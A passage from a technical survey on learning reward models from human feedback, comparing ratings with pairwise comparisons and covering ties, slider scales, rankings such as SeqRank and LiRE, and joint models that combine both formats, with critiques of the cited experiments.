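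Kreutzer and colleagues fitted one reward model to the ratings by squared error and another to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. They tested how strongly each model's predictions correlated with the number of edits needed to make a translation match a human one. They also trained the translation system on each reward model and scored it with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The system scored 27.0 before this training. For comparison, they repeated the experiments with labels from an automatic score.

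| Labels | Correlation, ratings | Correlation, comparisons | BLEU, ratings | BLEU, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From people | 0.22 | 0.13 | 28.1 | 27.8 |
| Automatic | 0.26 | 0.13 | 28.2 | 27.8 |

(The correlations are negative in the original, because better translations need fewer edits.)

Ratings did better on both measures, and the difference in BLEU with human labels was statistically significant. The gap was just as wide with automatic labels, which contain no human inconsistency. So although Kreutzer and colleagues stress that reliable labels produce better reward models, reliability can't explain the advantage of ratings. More likely, the learning method extracted more information from 800 separate values than from 400 differences.

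Both groups judged the same texts, so they read roughly the same amount, but the raters had to give twice as many answers. Nobody reported how long either task took. The human labels also played a limited part in training, since each batch had an 80% chance of coming from a larger set of automatically scored translations. In an earlier trial, some of the same researchers had failed to improve a system using 148,000 ratings on a five-star scale from users of an online shop, and they blamed unreliable ratings.

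### When the two formats contradict each other

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked how often ratings imply a different preference from a direct comparison. They used 500 pairs of answers from a small language model, Alpaca-7B. Thirteen workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each answer on its own from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared the two answers in each pair and could call them equal. The table combines the judgments of three workers per item.

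| Order implied by the ratings | Compared as equal | First preferred | Second preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The results differed for 59.4% of the pairs. Only 14.2% were reversals. In the other cases, one group treated the answers as equal and the other preferred one of them. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people instead of 59.4% because it swaps the human and language-model figures.)

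Agreement was still poor. Ratings and comparisons matched 40.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance given how often each answer occurred. When both groups picked a winner, they picked the same one in about two-thirds of cases.

It is much less clear that the format caused this. Different people gave the ratings and the comparisons, and people often disagree within one format. In the same data, a fourth worker's comparison matched the majority of the other three only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side said "equal". To isolate the effect of the format, Bansal and colleagues would have needed a second group of comparers to measure how often two such groups disagree. They repeated the analysis with other sets of three workers per item, but each still mixed the effect of format with the difference between the raters and the comparers. Reversed pairs also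 had closer ratings than matching ones (1.28 points apart on average, compared with 1.58), which is what ordinary noise would produce.

Datasets with many labelers per answer could provide the missing baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) includes one, with 25 ratings for each of 750 answers, plus 12,500 pairwise judgments.

#### Do people look for different things?

Bansal and colleagues think that people attend to different qualities in each format. To test this, they collected scores for two answers shown side by side. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the ranking from these scores disagreed with the ranking from scores given to each answer alone. So rankings can disagree even when both formats use scores. Seeing the other answer may change what people notice, but this test also lacks a baseline. Bansal and colleagues don't specify whether people or a language model gave the side-by-side scores,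 or report how well these scores matched the direct comparisons.

Workers also explained their ratings and preferences for 50 pairs of answers. For one pair, the task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question under a long list of rules, and both answers broke them. The workers who rated the answers one at a time checked them against the rules, and gave the first answer 4, 4 and 5 and the second 2, 1 and 2. Two of the three workers who compared the answers preferred the second. One thought it made more sense, and the other called the first "kind of boring in comparison."

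This is a believable account of how the formats could differ. A person rating a single answer can only measure it against the instructions, while a person comparing two can ask which is more appealing. But a few examples can't show how common the pattern is, and Bansal and colleagues describe it inconsistently. According to the abstract, people rate denser answers higher and prefer accuracy when comparing. In this example, they preferred the denser answer when comparing and marked it down when rating.

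The two formats agree much better when the same people use both. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), labelers read two answers, rated each on a five-point scale, and then said which was better and by how much. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference. Averaging over several labelers and removing outliers raised the correlation, and people who have just rated one answer higher have a reason to prefer it. Still, a correlation this high would be unlikely if a rating scale by itself made people value different things.

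#### The format of the final test

Bansal and colleagues found a related problem in evaluation, where the choice between ratings and comparisons changed which reward model did better. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B. People then judged the chosen answers against those of a stronger model. When people compared answers directly, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people rated answers one at a time, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively.

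Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favors models trained on the same format. With human judges, the evidence is stronger for one format than the other, because the second difference is only 0.7 points on 553 prompts and could easily be chance. But the size of the advantage clearly depended on how people judged the results. An experiment that tests both reward models only with pairwise comparisons may therefore favor the model trained on comparisons.

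### What developers collect

Developers of language models have mostly collected comparisons. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had labelers rank four to nine answers to each prompt "to speed up comparison collection". One ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The labelers also rated overall quality from 1 to 7, but OpenAI trained the reward model on the rankings and used the ratings to evaluate models. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier done the same.

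Anthropic's labelers stated how strongly they preferred an answer, but the company dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal, according to its 2022 paper as quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025). For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, and labelers graded each preference from "significantly better" to "negligibly better or unsure". The share of near-ties rose sharply as the models improved. Comparisons therefore lose information late in training, much as ratings do when nearly every answer is good. For the multimodal part of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta again collected comparisons, using a seven-point scale, and also let labelers correct the preferred answer.

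NVIDIA collected both ratings and comparisons for HelpSteer2-Preference and then moved toward comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 pairs of answers judged by more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. For each pair, a person chose one of six graded preferences, with no option for a tie, or marked both answers as invalid.

Asking labelers how much better one answer is than another brings back some of the problems of rating scales, because different groups may use the grades differently. In that dataset, labelers from one company mostly gave clear preferences, while those from another more often said "slightly better". Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the companies trained their labelers differently, though the prompts differed too.

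Ratings remain common in evaluation. For Cohere's *Command A* (2025), labelers score each of two answers from 1 to 5 and then choose between them, with ties allowed. Recent research projects still collect comparisons for reward models, including the two 2026 projects on research reports and on memory.

This record shows that people can supply comparisons by the million and that developers can train useful models on them, but not that ratings would have worked worse. A format can spread from project to project without anyone testing it again. Stiennon and colleagues justify their choice of comparisons in one footnote that cites other work, and the InstructGPT researchers followed their method. HelpSteer3-Preference follows HelpSteer2-Preference, which adopted the forced choice from Anthropic and Meta.

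#### The test at NVIDIA

HelpSteer2-Preference, unusually, lets both formats be tested on the same prompts and answers. At first, the labelers agreed only moderately on the strength and direction of their preferences, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.49 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). After filtering, kappa was 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the helpfulness ratings. But the filter kept the three most similar judgments for each pair and then removed pairs without a clear winner, so the higher kappa isn't good evidence that comparisons are more reliable.

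The same filter makes another finding harder to interpret. When two answers had equal helpfulness ratings, labelers still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues plausibly take this as a sign that people make finer distinctions when comparing answers than when rating them. But some of these preferences may be guesses, because three to five people judged each pair and none could call it a tie. If five people guess between "slightly better" for one answer and "slightly better" for the other, at least three always agree, and the filter keeps those three. With four people, at least three agree 62.5% of the time, and with three people, all agree 25% of the time.

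The reward models performed almost identically. On RewardBench, a test of 2,985 choices between a better and a worse answer, the model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 and the best one trained only on preferences scored 92.7. The preference model's training used the stated strength of each preference, and without it the score was 91.5. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels.

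The result is convincing for labels of this kind, but it doesn't settle which format makes better use of a labeler's time. Every labeler read both answers and gave both kinds of label, so the study can't show how long either would take on its own. The test, RewardBench, also has limits. In 2025, Wang, Zeng and colleagues called it no longer relevant for the best reward models, partly because scores were close to the maximum and partly because some answers could be identified from superficial features.

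The reward model trained on ratings usually predicts scores between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every answer below a chosen score. Scores from a Bradley–Terry model have no fixed range (those from one NVIDIA model ran from −33.5 to 2.7), and only their order among answers to the same prompt has a clear meaning.

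## Ties, strength of preference and longer rankings

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information. Allowing ties raises the limit to 1.6 bits. A slider with 21 positions can carry up to 4.4 bits, and a ranking of six clips up to 9.5. Real answers carry less, and more detailed answers take more effort or depend on stronger assumptions about how people judge.

### What to do with a tie

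A program can discard ties, count each as half a preference for either clip, or give ties a probability of their own. The statisticians Rao and Kupper published a model of the last kind in 1967. They assumed that people name a winner only when one option seems better by more than a threshold $\delta$. For clips with returns $R_1$ and $R_2$,

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2 - \delta)}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) - P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)$$

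When $\delta = 0$, ties never occur and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses such a threshold for the answer "About Equal" and calls it the minimum perceivable difference.

Suppose two clips have returns of 2 and 1, and $\delta$ is 1. The labeler prefers the better clip 50% of the time, prefers the worse one 12% and calls a tie 38%. Splitting the ties evenly gives the better clip 69% of the preferences, which corresponds to a return gap of 0.80 under the Bradley–Terry model. Discarding the ties gives it 81%, for a gap of 1.43. The table adds a second pair, with returns of 4 and 1.

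| Treatment of ties | Fitted gap, true gap 1 | Fitted gap, true gap 3 | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 1.43 | 3.89 | 2.7 |
| Split half and half | 0.80 | 2.61 | 3.3 |
| Own probability | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Only the ratio affects which behavior gets the most reward, and neither shortcut distorts it much. The bigger problem with discarding ties is the lost data, which is 38% of the labels for the first pair and more for closer pairs.

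Davidson's model of 1970 has no threshold. It makes a tie more likely the closer the two returns are:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\, e^{(R_1+R_2)/2}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2} + \nu\, e^{(R_1+R_2)/2}}$$

The parameter $\nu$ sets how readily the labeler declares a tie. The answers that aren't ties follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so if people behave this way, discarding ties loses information but doesn't distort the estimated gaps between trajectories.

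A tie is most informative when the clips look different. If a rater ties a fast, unsteady run of the cheetah with a slow, smooth one, they value the extra speed about as much as the lost smoothness. A tie between two nearly identical clips adds almost no information, because a reward model would give them similar values anyway. In their user studies, Bıyık and colleagues therefore asked people after each question whether they could tell the options apart, as well as how easy it had been to choose.

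A tie does not show whether both clips are good or both are bad, however different they are. In *Multi-Type Preference Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that has to guide a ball to a target. Two runs failed and earned a true reward of zero, but the reward model gave them different values. Their method adds the squared difference between the predicted returns of tied clips to the usual loss, which pulls the two values together. Two successful runs would also have been labeled a tie, so the reward model can learn that these runs were poor only if the labeler also prefers a successful run to one of them. The tie then extends that result to the other.

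In this task, over 95% of the simulated labeler's answers were ties. When Liu, Xu and colleagues added their loss to four existing methods, the average return rose from about 1 to between 165 and 718, out of a possible 1,000. Across eight tasks with less extreme baselines, the average gain was 27%. Each setting had only five runs, so many of the individual gains could be due to chance. On one task, for example, PEBBLE's return rose from 513 to 535, with a standard deviation above 300.

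The results are good evidence for using ties when they are common, but the researchers didn't test their loss against half-and-half labels. Their labeler also called two clips a tie whenever their returns differed by less than a tenth of the agent's average return over a clip of that length. This threshold rises as the agent improves, so the same two clips could have a clear winner early in training and tie later. People may well do this too, and a model with a fixed $\delta$ would then be wrong about some of their ties.

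### How much better

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, the labeler sets a slider anywhere from −1 (a strong preference for one trajectory) to 1 (a strong preference for the other). Wilde and colleagues assume that a labeler who makes no errors sets it to

$$\psi = \frac{R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2)}{\alpha D}$$

and stops at the end of the slider if the result lies beyond it. Here $D$ is the largest difference in value that this labeler sees between any two trajectories, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of $D$ at which the labeler already pushes the slider all the way. If $D$ is 10, a difference of 4 puts the slider at 0.4 when $\alpha$ is 1 and at 0.8 when $\alpha$ is 0.5. The model then adds normally distributed noise and rounds the result to the nearest slider position.

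A slider answer can show the relative size of differences, while a choice shows only which run the labeler prefers. If the same labeler sets 0.4 for one pair and 0.2 for another, the first difference is about twice as large. Wilde and colleagues prove that, without noise, the worst-case error after slider answers is never larger than after choices about the same pairs. The slider doesn't show how good either run is in absolute terms, because two terrible runs can differ as much as two excellent ones.

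They tested the slider in a driving simulation with 284 runs per method. The reward was a weighted sum of ten known features, such as speed and distance to another car, so the program had to learn only ten weights instead of a neural network. The baseline was a three-way answer that allowed ties. Alignment in the table measures how closely the learned weights match the true ones, with 1 for a perfect match, and the reward is a share of the best possible. (The figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives slightly different ones.)

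| How the program chose 20 questions | Alignment, slider | Alignment, three-way | Reward, slider | Reward, three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most expected information | 0.90 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Largest possible regret | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| At random | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

When questions were chosen to be informative, ten slider answers led to an alignment of 0.81, slightly better than twenty three-way answers. But the three-way labeler called ties very freely, because the program rounded the slider to −1, 0 or 1 and so turned anything below half of the labeler's saturation point into a tie. For a labeler with $\alpha = 1$, that includes every difference smaller than half the largest possible one. Wilde and colleagues defend the comparison as fair because this version of the three-way answer did better than the one in *Asking Easy Questions* and slightly better than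 forced choices. A three-way labeler with a narrower range for ties might still have come closer to the slider.

#### Prediction improved more than behavior

In two user studies, 18 and 14 people taught a robot arm to serve a drink the way they liked. Their preferences included which drink it served, how fast it moved and whether it passed over a pan. Each person answered ten questions per method, plus a separate ten with the slider to test how well each learned reward function predicted new answers.

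| Study | Method | Predicted log-likelihood | Rating of the resulting trajectory (1–5) | Ease (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, random questions | Slider | −36.2 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| First, random questions | Three-way | −51.2 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Second, informative questions | Slider | −28.8 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Second, informative questions | Three-way | −46.0 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

Log-likelihoods closer to zero are better. The slider's advantage was highly significant in both studies, and it remained significant in a smaller test that mixed slider and three-way answers, so the test format doesn't fully explain it. But people didn't rate the resulting trajectories significantly higher. They also found the slider harder to use and didn't find it more expressive, although it was designed to be.

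Even the predictions may have been poor in absolute terms. If the scores are natural logarithms of the probabilities of the 21 slider positions, a program that gave every position the same probability would score about −30. In a pilot with three people, a noise level of 0.35 fitted their answers best. That is higher than in the noisier of the simulations, where the slider's advantage in log-likelihood had nearly disappeared. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that their model of how people place the slider may be inaccurate.

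A slider can bring back scale drift because its meaning depends on the largest difference the labeler can imagine. A labeler who has seen the cheetah only lie down and crawl may move the slider to the far end to prefer crawling. After seeing the cheetah run, the same labeler may choose 0.2 for the same pair. The program learns one value of $\alpha D$ per person, which corrects for differences between people but not for this change over time. The user studies hardly tested for drift, since each took one short session with a fixed set of 120 trajectories.

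This kind of drift does less harm than drift in ratings because the labeler still moves the slider toward the same clip. The order of the clips stays the same even when the recorded strength of preference is wrong. If the strengths seem unreliable, a program can ignore them and use only the choices.

#### Graded labels and the wisdom of the crowd

Labels such as "slightly better" record strength of preference on a scale with only a few levels. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) extends the practice of labelling a tie as 0.5 by allowing other numbers between 0 and 1 as labels in the Bradley–Terry loss. The paper assumes only that the labels for a pair average out to the true probability of preferring the first option, an assumption it relates to the wisdom of the crowd.

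If that probability is 0.73, ordinary labels equal 1 in 73% of cases and 0 in the rest, with a variance of 0.20. Labels that equal 1 in 50% of cases, 0.5 in 46% and 0 in 4% also average 0.73, but their variance is only 0.08. The reward model is therefore trained toward the same average with less noise. In the paper's first experiment, reward models became more accurate as the number of label levels rose from two to three to five, both on data like the training data and on new kinds of data.

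This assumption may fail because someone has to decide which number "slightly better" stands for, and if labelers as a group use the phrase too freely, collecting more labels won't correct the error. Even ties can break the assumption. In the earlier example with returns of 2 and 1, labeling ties as half-and-half gave an average label of 0.69 instead of the 0.73 that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. That bias is small, but the bias from grades could be much larger, since labelers from the two companies that worked for NVIDIA differed in how often they said "slightly better".

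### Ranking several clips at once

A ranking says nothing explicit about strength, but it covers many pairs. The Plackett–Luce model treats it as a series of choices, in which the labeler picks the best of all $K$ clips, then the best of those left, and so on. If $\sigma^1$ is the clip ranked first and $\sigma^K$ the one ranked last, the probability of the ranking is

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2 \succ \dots \succ \sigma^K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{R(\sigma^i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{R(\sigma^j)}}$$

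With two clips, the Plackett–Luce model is the same as the Bradley–Terry model. With three clips that have returns of 2, 1 and 0, the labeler picks the best clip first with probability 0.67 and then the second-best with probability 0.73, so the correct order has a probability of 0.49. Treating the ranking as three separate comparisons gives 0.47, and also assigns a probability of 13% to cyclic answers, which are impossible in a ranking.

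Rankings can reveal disagreements between labelers that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose half the labelers rank three clips A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if everyone guessed, but the rankings show the two groups because B always comes second. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) use rankings to learn several reward functions from people who want different things, without knowing who gave which answer. They show theoretically that, under the Plackett–Luce model, enough rankings of six trajectories can separate two groups.

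Myers and colleagues simulated two kinds of labeler and found that a pair of reward functions improved with more rankings but a single reward function didn't. They also had fifty people rank sets of six trajectories in two user studies. Choosing the sets by how much information they were expected to provide reduced the number of rankings needed by about 35% in one study and 10% in the other. Neither study included pairwise comparisons, so they don't show whether ranking six trajectories is worth the extra time.

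### Building a ranking from simple comparisons

A program can also build the ranking from ordinary pairwise comparisons. In SeqRank, the method Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2023) present in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, each new question reuses a clip from an earlier one. One version compares each new clip with the previous clip, and the other compares it with the best clip so far, much as Akrour's group did in 2012. If a new clip beats the best one, the program infers that it also beats every clip the old best had beaten. On average, the first version yields 1.39 ordered pairs per question and the second nearly 2.

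The number of pairs overstates how much information the labels provide. If 100 clips arrive in random order, the last has only a 1% chance of beating the best of the other 99, so comparing the two provides about 0.08 bits of information. The order among the many clips that lost remains largely unknown.

In simulations, comparing with the best clip still raised the average return by 29% on five movement tasks and the success rate by 25% on six robot-arm tasks, relative to separate pairs. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement in return came from one task, in which a four-legged robot had to walk. When five people trained a simulated cheetah from scratch with 200 answers per method, comparing with the best clip gave a 48% higher average reward than separate pairs did.

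In the study's satisfaction survey, comparing with the best clip scored 3.93 out of 5 and comparing separate pairs scored 2.20. The survey also covered 30 people who had adjusted a pretrained agent. Participants found it convenient to compare against a favorite. They also had to watch only one unfamiliar clip per question, as with a rating, which removes part of the extra viewing time that makes comparisons slow.

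#### Sorting every new clip into a list

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, go further and find each clip's place in a complete ranking. Their method, LiRE, keeps a list of groups from worst to best, with clips that tie in the same group. It adds a new clip as follows:

1. Ask the labeler to compare the new clip with one from the middle group.
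2. If they tie, put the new clip in that group.
3. If the new clip is better, repeat the question with the middle of the groups above. If it is worse, use the groups below.
4. If no groups are left to check, make a new group at that point in the list.

Adding a clip to a ranked list of 15 groups takes at most four questions. The program then trains on every pair in the list, counting a tie as half a preference for each clip. In the main experiments, 100 questions produced a list of about 47 clips in nine groups, which yielded about 1,130 pairs. The first version of SeqRank yielded about 220 pairs from the same number of questions.

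A ranked list covers fewer different clips than separate pairs do for the same number of comparisons, since 100 separate comparisons would have covered 200 clips. Longer lists still did better. On a task in which a robot arm presses a button, 500 questions led to a success rate of 78% with one long list, 67% with five lists and 37% with separate pairs.

The last three figures also depend on a change to the Bradley–Terry formula. Choi and colleagues replace $e^{R}$ with $R$ and keep returns positive, so the probability of preferring a clip is its return divided by the sum of the two returns. This increases the differences between good clips. The table shows the two changes separately. It averages the published success rates over eight robot-arm tasks, with 500 simulated answers per method. A pass is one round of training the reward model on its labels.

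| Formula and training | Separate pairs | SeqRank | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula, 300 passes | 40% | 50% | 46% |
| New formula, 300 passes | 54% | 62% | 75% |
| Usual formula, 5,000 passes | 57% | not reported | 75% |

With the usual formula and short training, LiRE did slightly worse than SeqRank. Much of its apparent advantage over separate pairs came from the new formula. But the list itself also helps. With longer training, using the list raised success from 57% to 75% without any change to the formula.

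The list shows how strongly the labeler prefers one clip to another, as Choi and colleagues say, but only in a limited sense. If the order from worst to best is lying, crawling, running, then the labeler must prefer running to lying more strongly than running to crawling. The list doesn't show whether the step from crawling to running is larger than the step from lying to crawling. The spacing in the reward model has to come from elsewhere, including the choice of formula, which may be why the formula mattered so much.

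A simplified Plackett–Luce loss, based only on which of ten sampled clips should come first, averaged 67%, compared with 75% for the pairwise loss. Almost all of the difference came from one task, and the averages on the other seven were equal.

#### How one mistake spreads

A wrong answer reverses only one pair in a separate comparison but can reverse many in a sorted list. Suppose the list has 15 groups with one clip each, and the new clip is better than all of them. If the labeler presses the wrong key on the first question, the program places the new clip below the eighth group. The next three answers, even if correct, can only move it up to just below that group, so the one mistake reverses eight of the 15 new pairs.

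The misplaced clip can then cause the program to misplace others. If it later serves as the middle clip, the labeler will correctly prefer it to an average new clip, and the program will put the new clip in the lower half of the list.

Mistakes about nearly equal clips are much less harmful. If the new clip is slightly better than the eighth and the labeler misjudges them, it still ends up right next to its proper place. The harm to sorting therefore depends on whether labelers mostly confuse similar clips or mostly press wrong keys. Choi and colleagues simulated the worse case, in which any answer was equally likely to be wrong. LiRE's performance fell less than that of separate pairs, and on a lever-pulling task LiRE did better with 30% of answers wrong than separate pairs did with none wrong.

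Ties cause errors even when every answer is correct. The simulated labeler called a tie if two returns differed by less than 12.5. Clips with returns of 0 and 20 each tie with a clip at 10, so all three can land in one group, although the labeler would tell 0 and 20 apart. When the researchers doubled the threshold, the list's advantage on the button task nearly disappeared. Sorting therefore works best with labelers who make fine distinctions and call few ties.

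In the only test with human answers, one of the paper's authors gave 200 answers per method on a new version of the button task. Under the usual formula, the success rate was 78% with LiRE, 41% with SeqRank and 38% with separate pairs. Under the new formula, the rates were 91%, 74% and 43%. The differences are large, but the labeler knew which method was new.

Sorting also makes it harder to divide the work, because each answer determines the next comparison. Several labelers can work at the same time if each builds a separate list. But then no comparison links the lists, and the best clip in one may be worse than the worst clip in another.

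## Reward models that use ratings and comparisons together

Ratings can show whether the best clip is any good, which even a perfect ranking doesn't, and comparisons can order clips that ratings put in the same class. Researchers could train a separate reward model on each format and average their predictions, but those predictions may be on different scales. A joint model instead assumes that each clip has a single hidden return and that ratings and comparisons are noisy measurements of it.

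For ratings, the joint model can use the labeler's threshold $b_j$ for a rating of $j$ or more, with $b_0 = -\infty$ and $b_n = \infty$. For comparisons, it can use the Bradley–Terry model. With $F(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the two formulas are

$$P(y=j) = F\left(\frac{b_{j+1}-R(\sigma)}{s_r}\right) - F\left(\frac{b_j-R(\sigma)}{s_r}\right), \qquad P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = F\left(\frac{R(\sigma^1)-R(\sigma^2)}{s_c}\right)$$

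Here $s_r$ and $s_c$ are the noise levels of ratings and comparisons, where a higher level means more random answers. If the labeler's errors are independent, the joint likelihood of the labels is the product of their individual probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of that product, so each rating and each comparison adds one term. If labelers can also report a tie, a model such as Rao and Kupper's replaces the second formula.

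Suppose a labeler rates clips A and B "good" and clip C "bad", and prefers A to B. If the labeler makes no mistakes, the table shows what can be concluded from each kind of label.

| Labels | Possible orders, best first | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | ABC, BAC | Which of the good clips is better |
| Comparison only | ABC, ACB, CAB | Where C belongs, and whether any clip is good |
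| Both | ABC | How large the steps are |

Two comparisons, A over B and B over C, would also have given the full order, but they would not have shown that B is good and C is bad.

Noisy labels make some reward functions more likely than others without ruling any out. If the threshold between "bad" and "good" is 0 and both noise levels are 1, returns of 2, 1 and −1 for A, B and C give the four labels a joint probability of 0.34. Swapping the returns of A and B lowers it to 0.13, entirely because the comparison becomes less likely. Lowering all three original returns by 3 instead reduces it to 0.02, entirely because the ratings' joint probability falls.

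### How much to trust each format

The noise levels matter most when the labels conflict. Suppose the labeler rates clip A "good" and clip B "bad" but prefers B when comparing them. The best fit gives A the higher return if $s_r$ is smaller than $s_c$, and B the higher return if $s_c$ is smaller. If they are equal, the two ratings and the comparison cancel, and both clips get the same return.

If people compare clips by rating each one in their heads, $s_c$ is about 1.4 times $s_r$, and the model should favor the ratings over the comparison. It should favor the comparison only if seeing the clips together removes more than half of the combined variance of two ratings. In the crowd experiments of Shah and colleagues, the reduction was probably that large for circles but not for ages, so no single setting is right for every task.

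Giving one feedback format too much weight lets its errors dominate training. If a labeler prefers the worse of two clips whose returns differ by 2, the mistake adds 2.1 to the loss when $s_c$ is 1, but 10 when $s_c$ is 0.2. In the second case, training can lower the total loss by fitting the mistaken comparison, even if the model then gets several correct ratings wrong.

A wrong noise level is less of a problem when a neural network learns from only one format. If the program sets the comparison noise level $s_c$ at half its true value, the network can halve all its returns and predict the same answers as before. It can't do this when it learns from both ratings and comparisons, because both depend on the same returns. Only the ratio of the two noise levels matters then, and rescaling the rewards can't correct a wrong ratio.

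Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested how much it matters to misjudge the noise in human feedback in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Their rationality coefficient $\beta$ is the inverse of the noise level, so a high $\beta$ means few mistakes. Simulated people gave demonstrations, comparisons or signals to stop in small grid worlds. To estimate $\beta$, the program first asked five questions about each of four known reward functions. It then used five more answers to infer an unknown reward function from 1,000 candidates. When the feedback was very noisy, the estimated $\beta$ worked much better than the common default of 1, and about as well as the true value.

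Overestimating $\beta$ did more harm than underestimating it. If a labeler prefers the worse of two clips whose returns differ by 2, the true reward function gives that answer a probability of 0.12 at $\beta = 1$ but only 0.00005 at $\beta = 5$, so one mistaken answer can almost rule out the true reward function when $\beta$ is set too high. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side. This is sensible for one format but harder to apply to two, because lowering one format's $\beta$ gives the other more relative weight.

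Ghosal and colleagues did not study ratings, but the same calibration would work for ratings too. A labeler could judge some clips by a given rule, such as distance covered, once with ratings and once with comparisons. This would measure how accurately the labeler applies someone else's rule, which may be easier than forming a consistent opinion. Ghosal and colleagues say they chose calibration for its simplicity, and note that a program could also estimate $\beta$ while learning the unknown reward.

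#### A rating as a comparison with a standard

The coefficient $\beta$ also appears in reward-rational choice, a framework that Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed in 2020. It treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and the probability of choosing option $C$ rises exponentially with its reward:

$$P(C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(C)}}{\sum_{C'} e^{\beta R(C')}}$$

For a comparison, the options are the two clips, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. A good-or-bad rating also fits if the options are the rated clip and an imagined clip that is only just good enough. If the imagined clip has a return of $b$, the probability of "good" is $F(\beta(R-b))$, which is the threshold model with two classes. Longer scales need one imagined clip for each threshold.

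A rating can be seen as a comparison with a standard that the labeler remembers. It therefore makes sense to fit ratings and comparisons to the same returns, but to give ratings a higher noise level, because a remembered standard is less stable than a clip on the screen.

The framework is harder to use for some other kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) note in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* that the framework treats a demonstration as a choice among all possible behaviors, which are usually too many to sum over. Their method uses only the order among observed clips and gives each source of feedback its own $\beta$.

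### Comparisons as links between rating scales

Comparisons can also help distinguish a strict labeler from one who saw worse clips. Suppose again that one labeler rates three runs of the cheetah 5, 4 and 3, and another rates three different runs 3, 2 and 1. Other people then compare the two runs that got a 3. If both labelers have the same standards, the two runs should be about equally good, and each should win half the time. If the second labeler saw runs as good as the first labeler's but rated them two classes lower, the run they gave a 3 is better by about two units. With a noise level of 1, it should win 88% of the time. The probability that it wins all of five independent comparisons is then 53%, versus 3% if the labelers have the same standards.

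The same approach can reveal scale drift. The model can use separate rating thresholds for Monday and Friday, and comparing clips rated on Monday with clips rated on Friday then shows how far the thresholds have moved. The model can therefore place all the clips on a single quality scale, even though the rating standard changed.

### Rating and comparing while walking

*ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) used both ratings and comparisons to learn which gaits people find comfortable in Atalante, a motorized exoskeleton that moves the wearer's legs. After trying each gait, the user puts it in a class such as "bad", "neutral" or "good", and can also say whether it was better than the one before. The comparison requires no extra walking because the user has just tried both gaits. If the user answers every question, 20 gaits yield 20 ratings and 19 comparisons.

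The ratings have an additional use here, which is to keep the user away from gaits that feel unsafe or uncomfortable. The lowest class forms what Li and colleagues call the region of avoidance. For each gait $a$, the algorithm estimates a value $\hat f(a)$ and its uncertainty $\hat\sigma(a)$, and tries the gait only if

$$\hat f(a) + \lambda\,\hat\sigma(a) > b_1$$

where $b_1$ is the upper limit of the lowest class. A negative $\lambda$ makes the algorithm cautious, since it then avoids gaits that it knows little about. Comparisons alone could not define this region, because a user can prefer one frightening gait to another.

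Li and colleagues give each format its own noise level. In their noise simulations, they made ratings noisier than comparisons, because a user must remember all earlier gaits to rate consistently but only the last two to compare. They set the noise levels and thresholds in advance, since estimating them during learning can take a lot of computation. In simulations with five classes, setting $\lambda$ to −0.45 reduced visits to the lowest class. Outside that class, the algorithm predicted preferences about as well as it did with no restriction, and it predicted ratings slightly better.

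Comparing each gait only with the previous one creates a chain of comparisons, which would be inefficient without ratings. Ratings reduce this problem by placing every gait on the same scale, although the order of the trials could still affect the ratings.

Three people without disabilities then tested the method on four gait features: step length, step duration, pelvic roll and pelvic pitch. The fitted models showed where the participants' preferences agreed and differed. This is good evidence that people can give both kinds of label in the same session, but three people are too few to show how much the second format improves the result.

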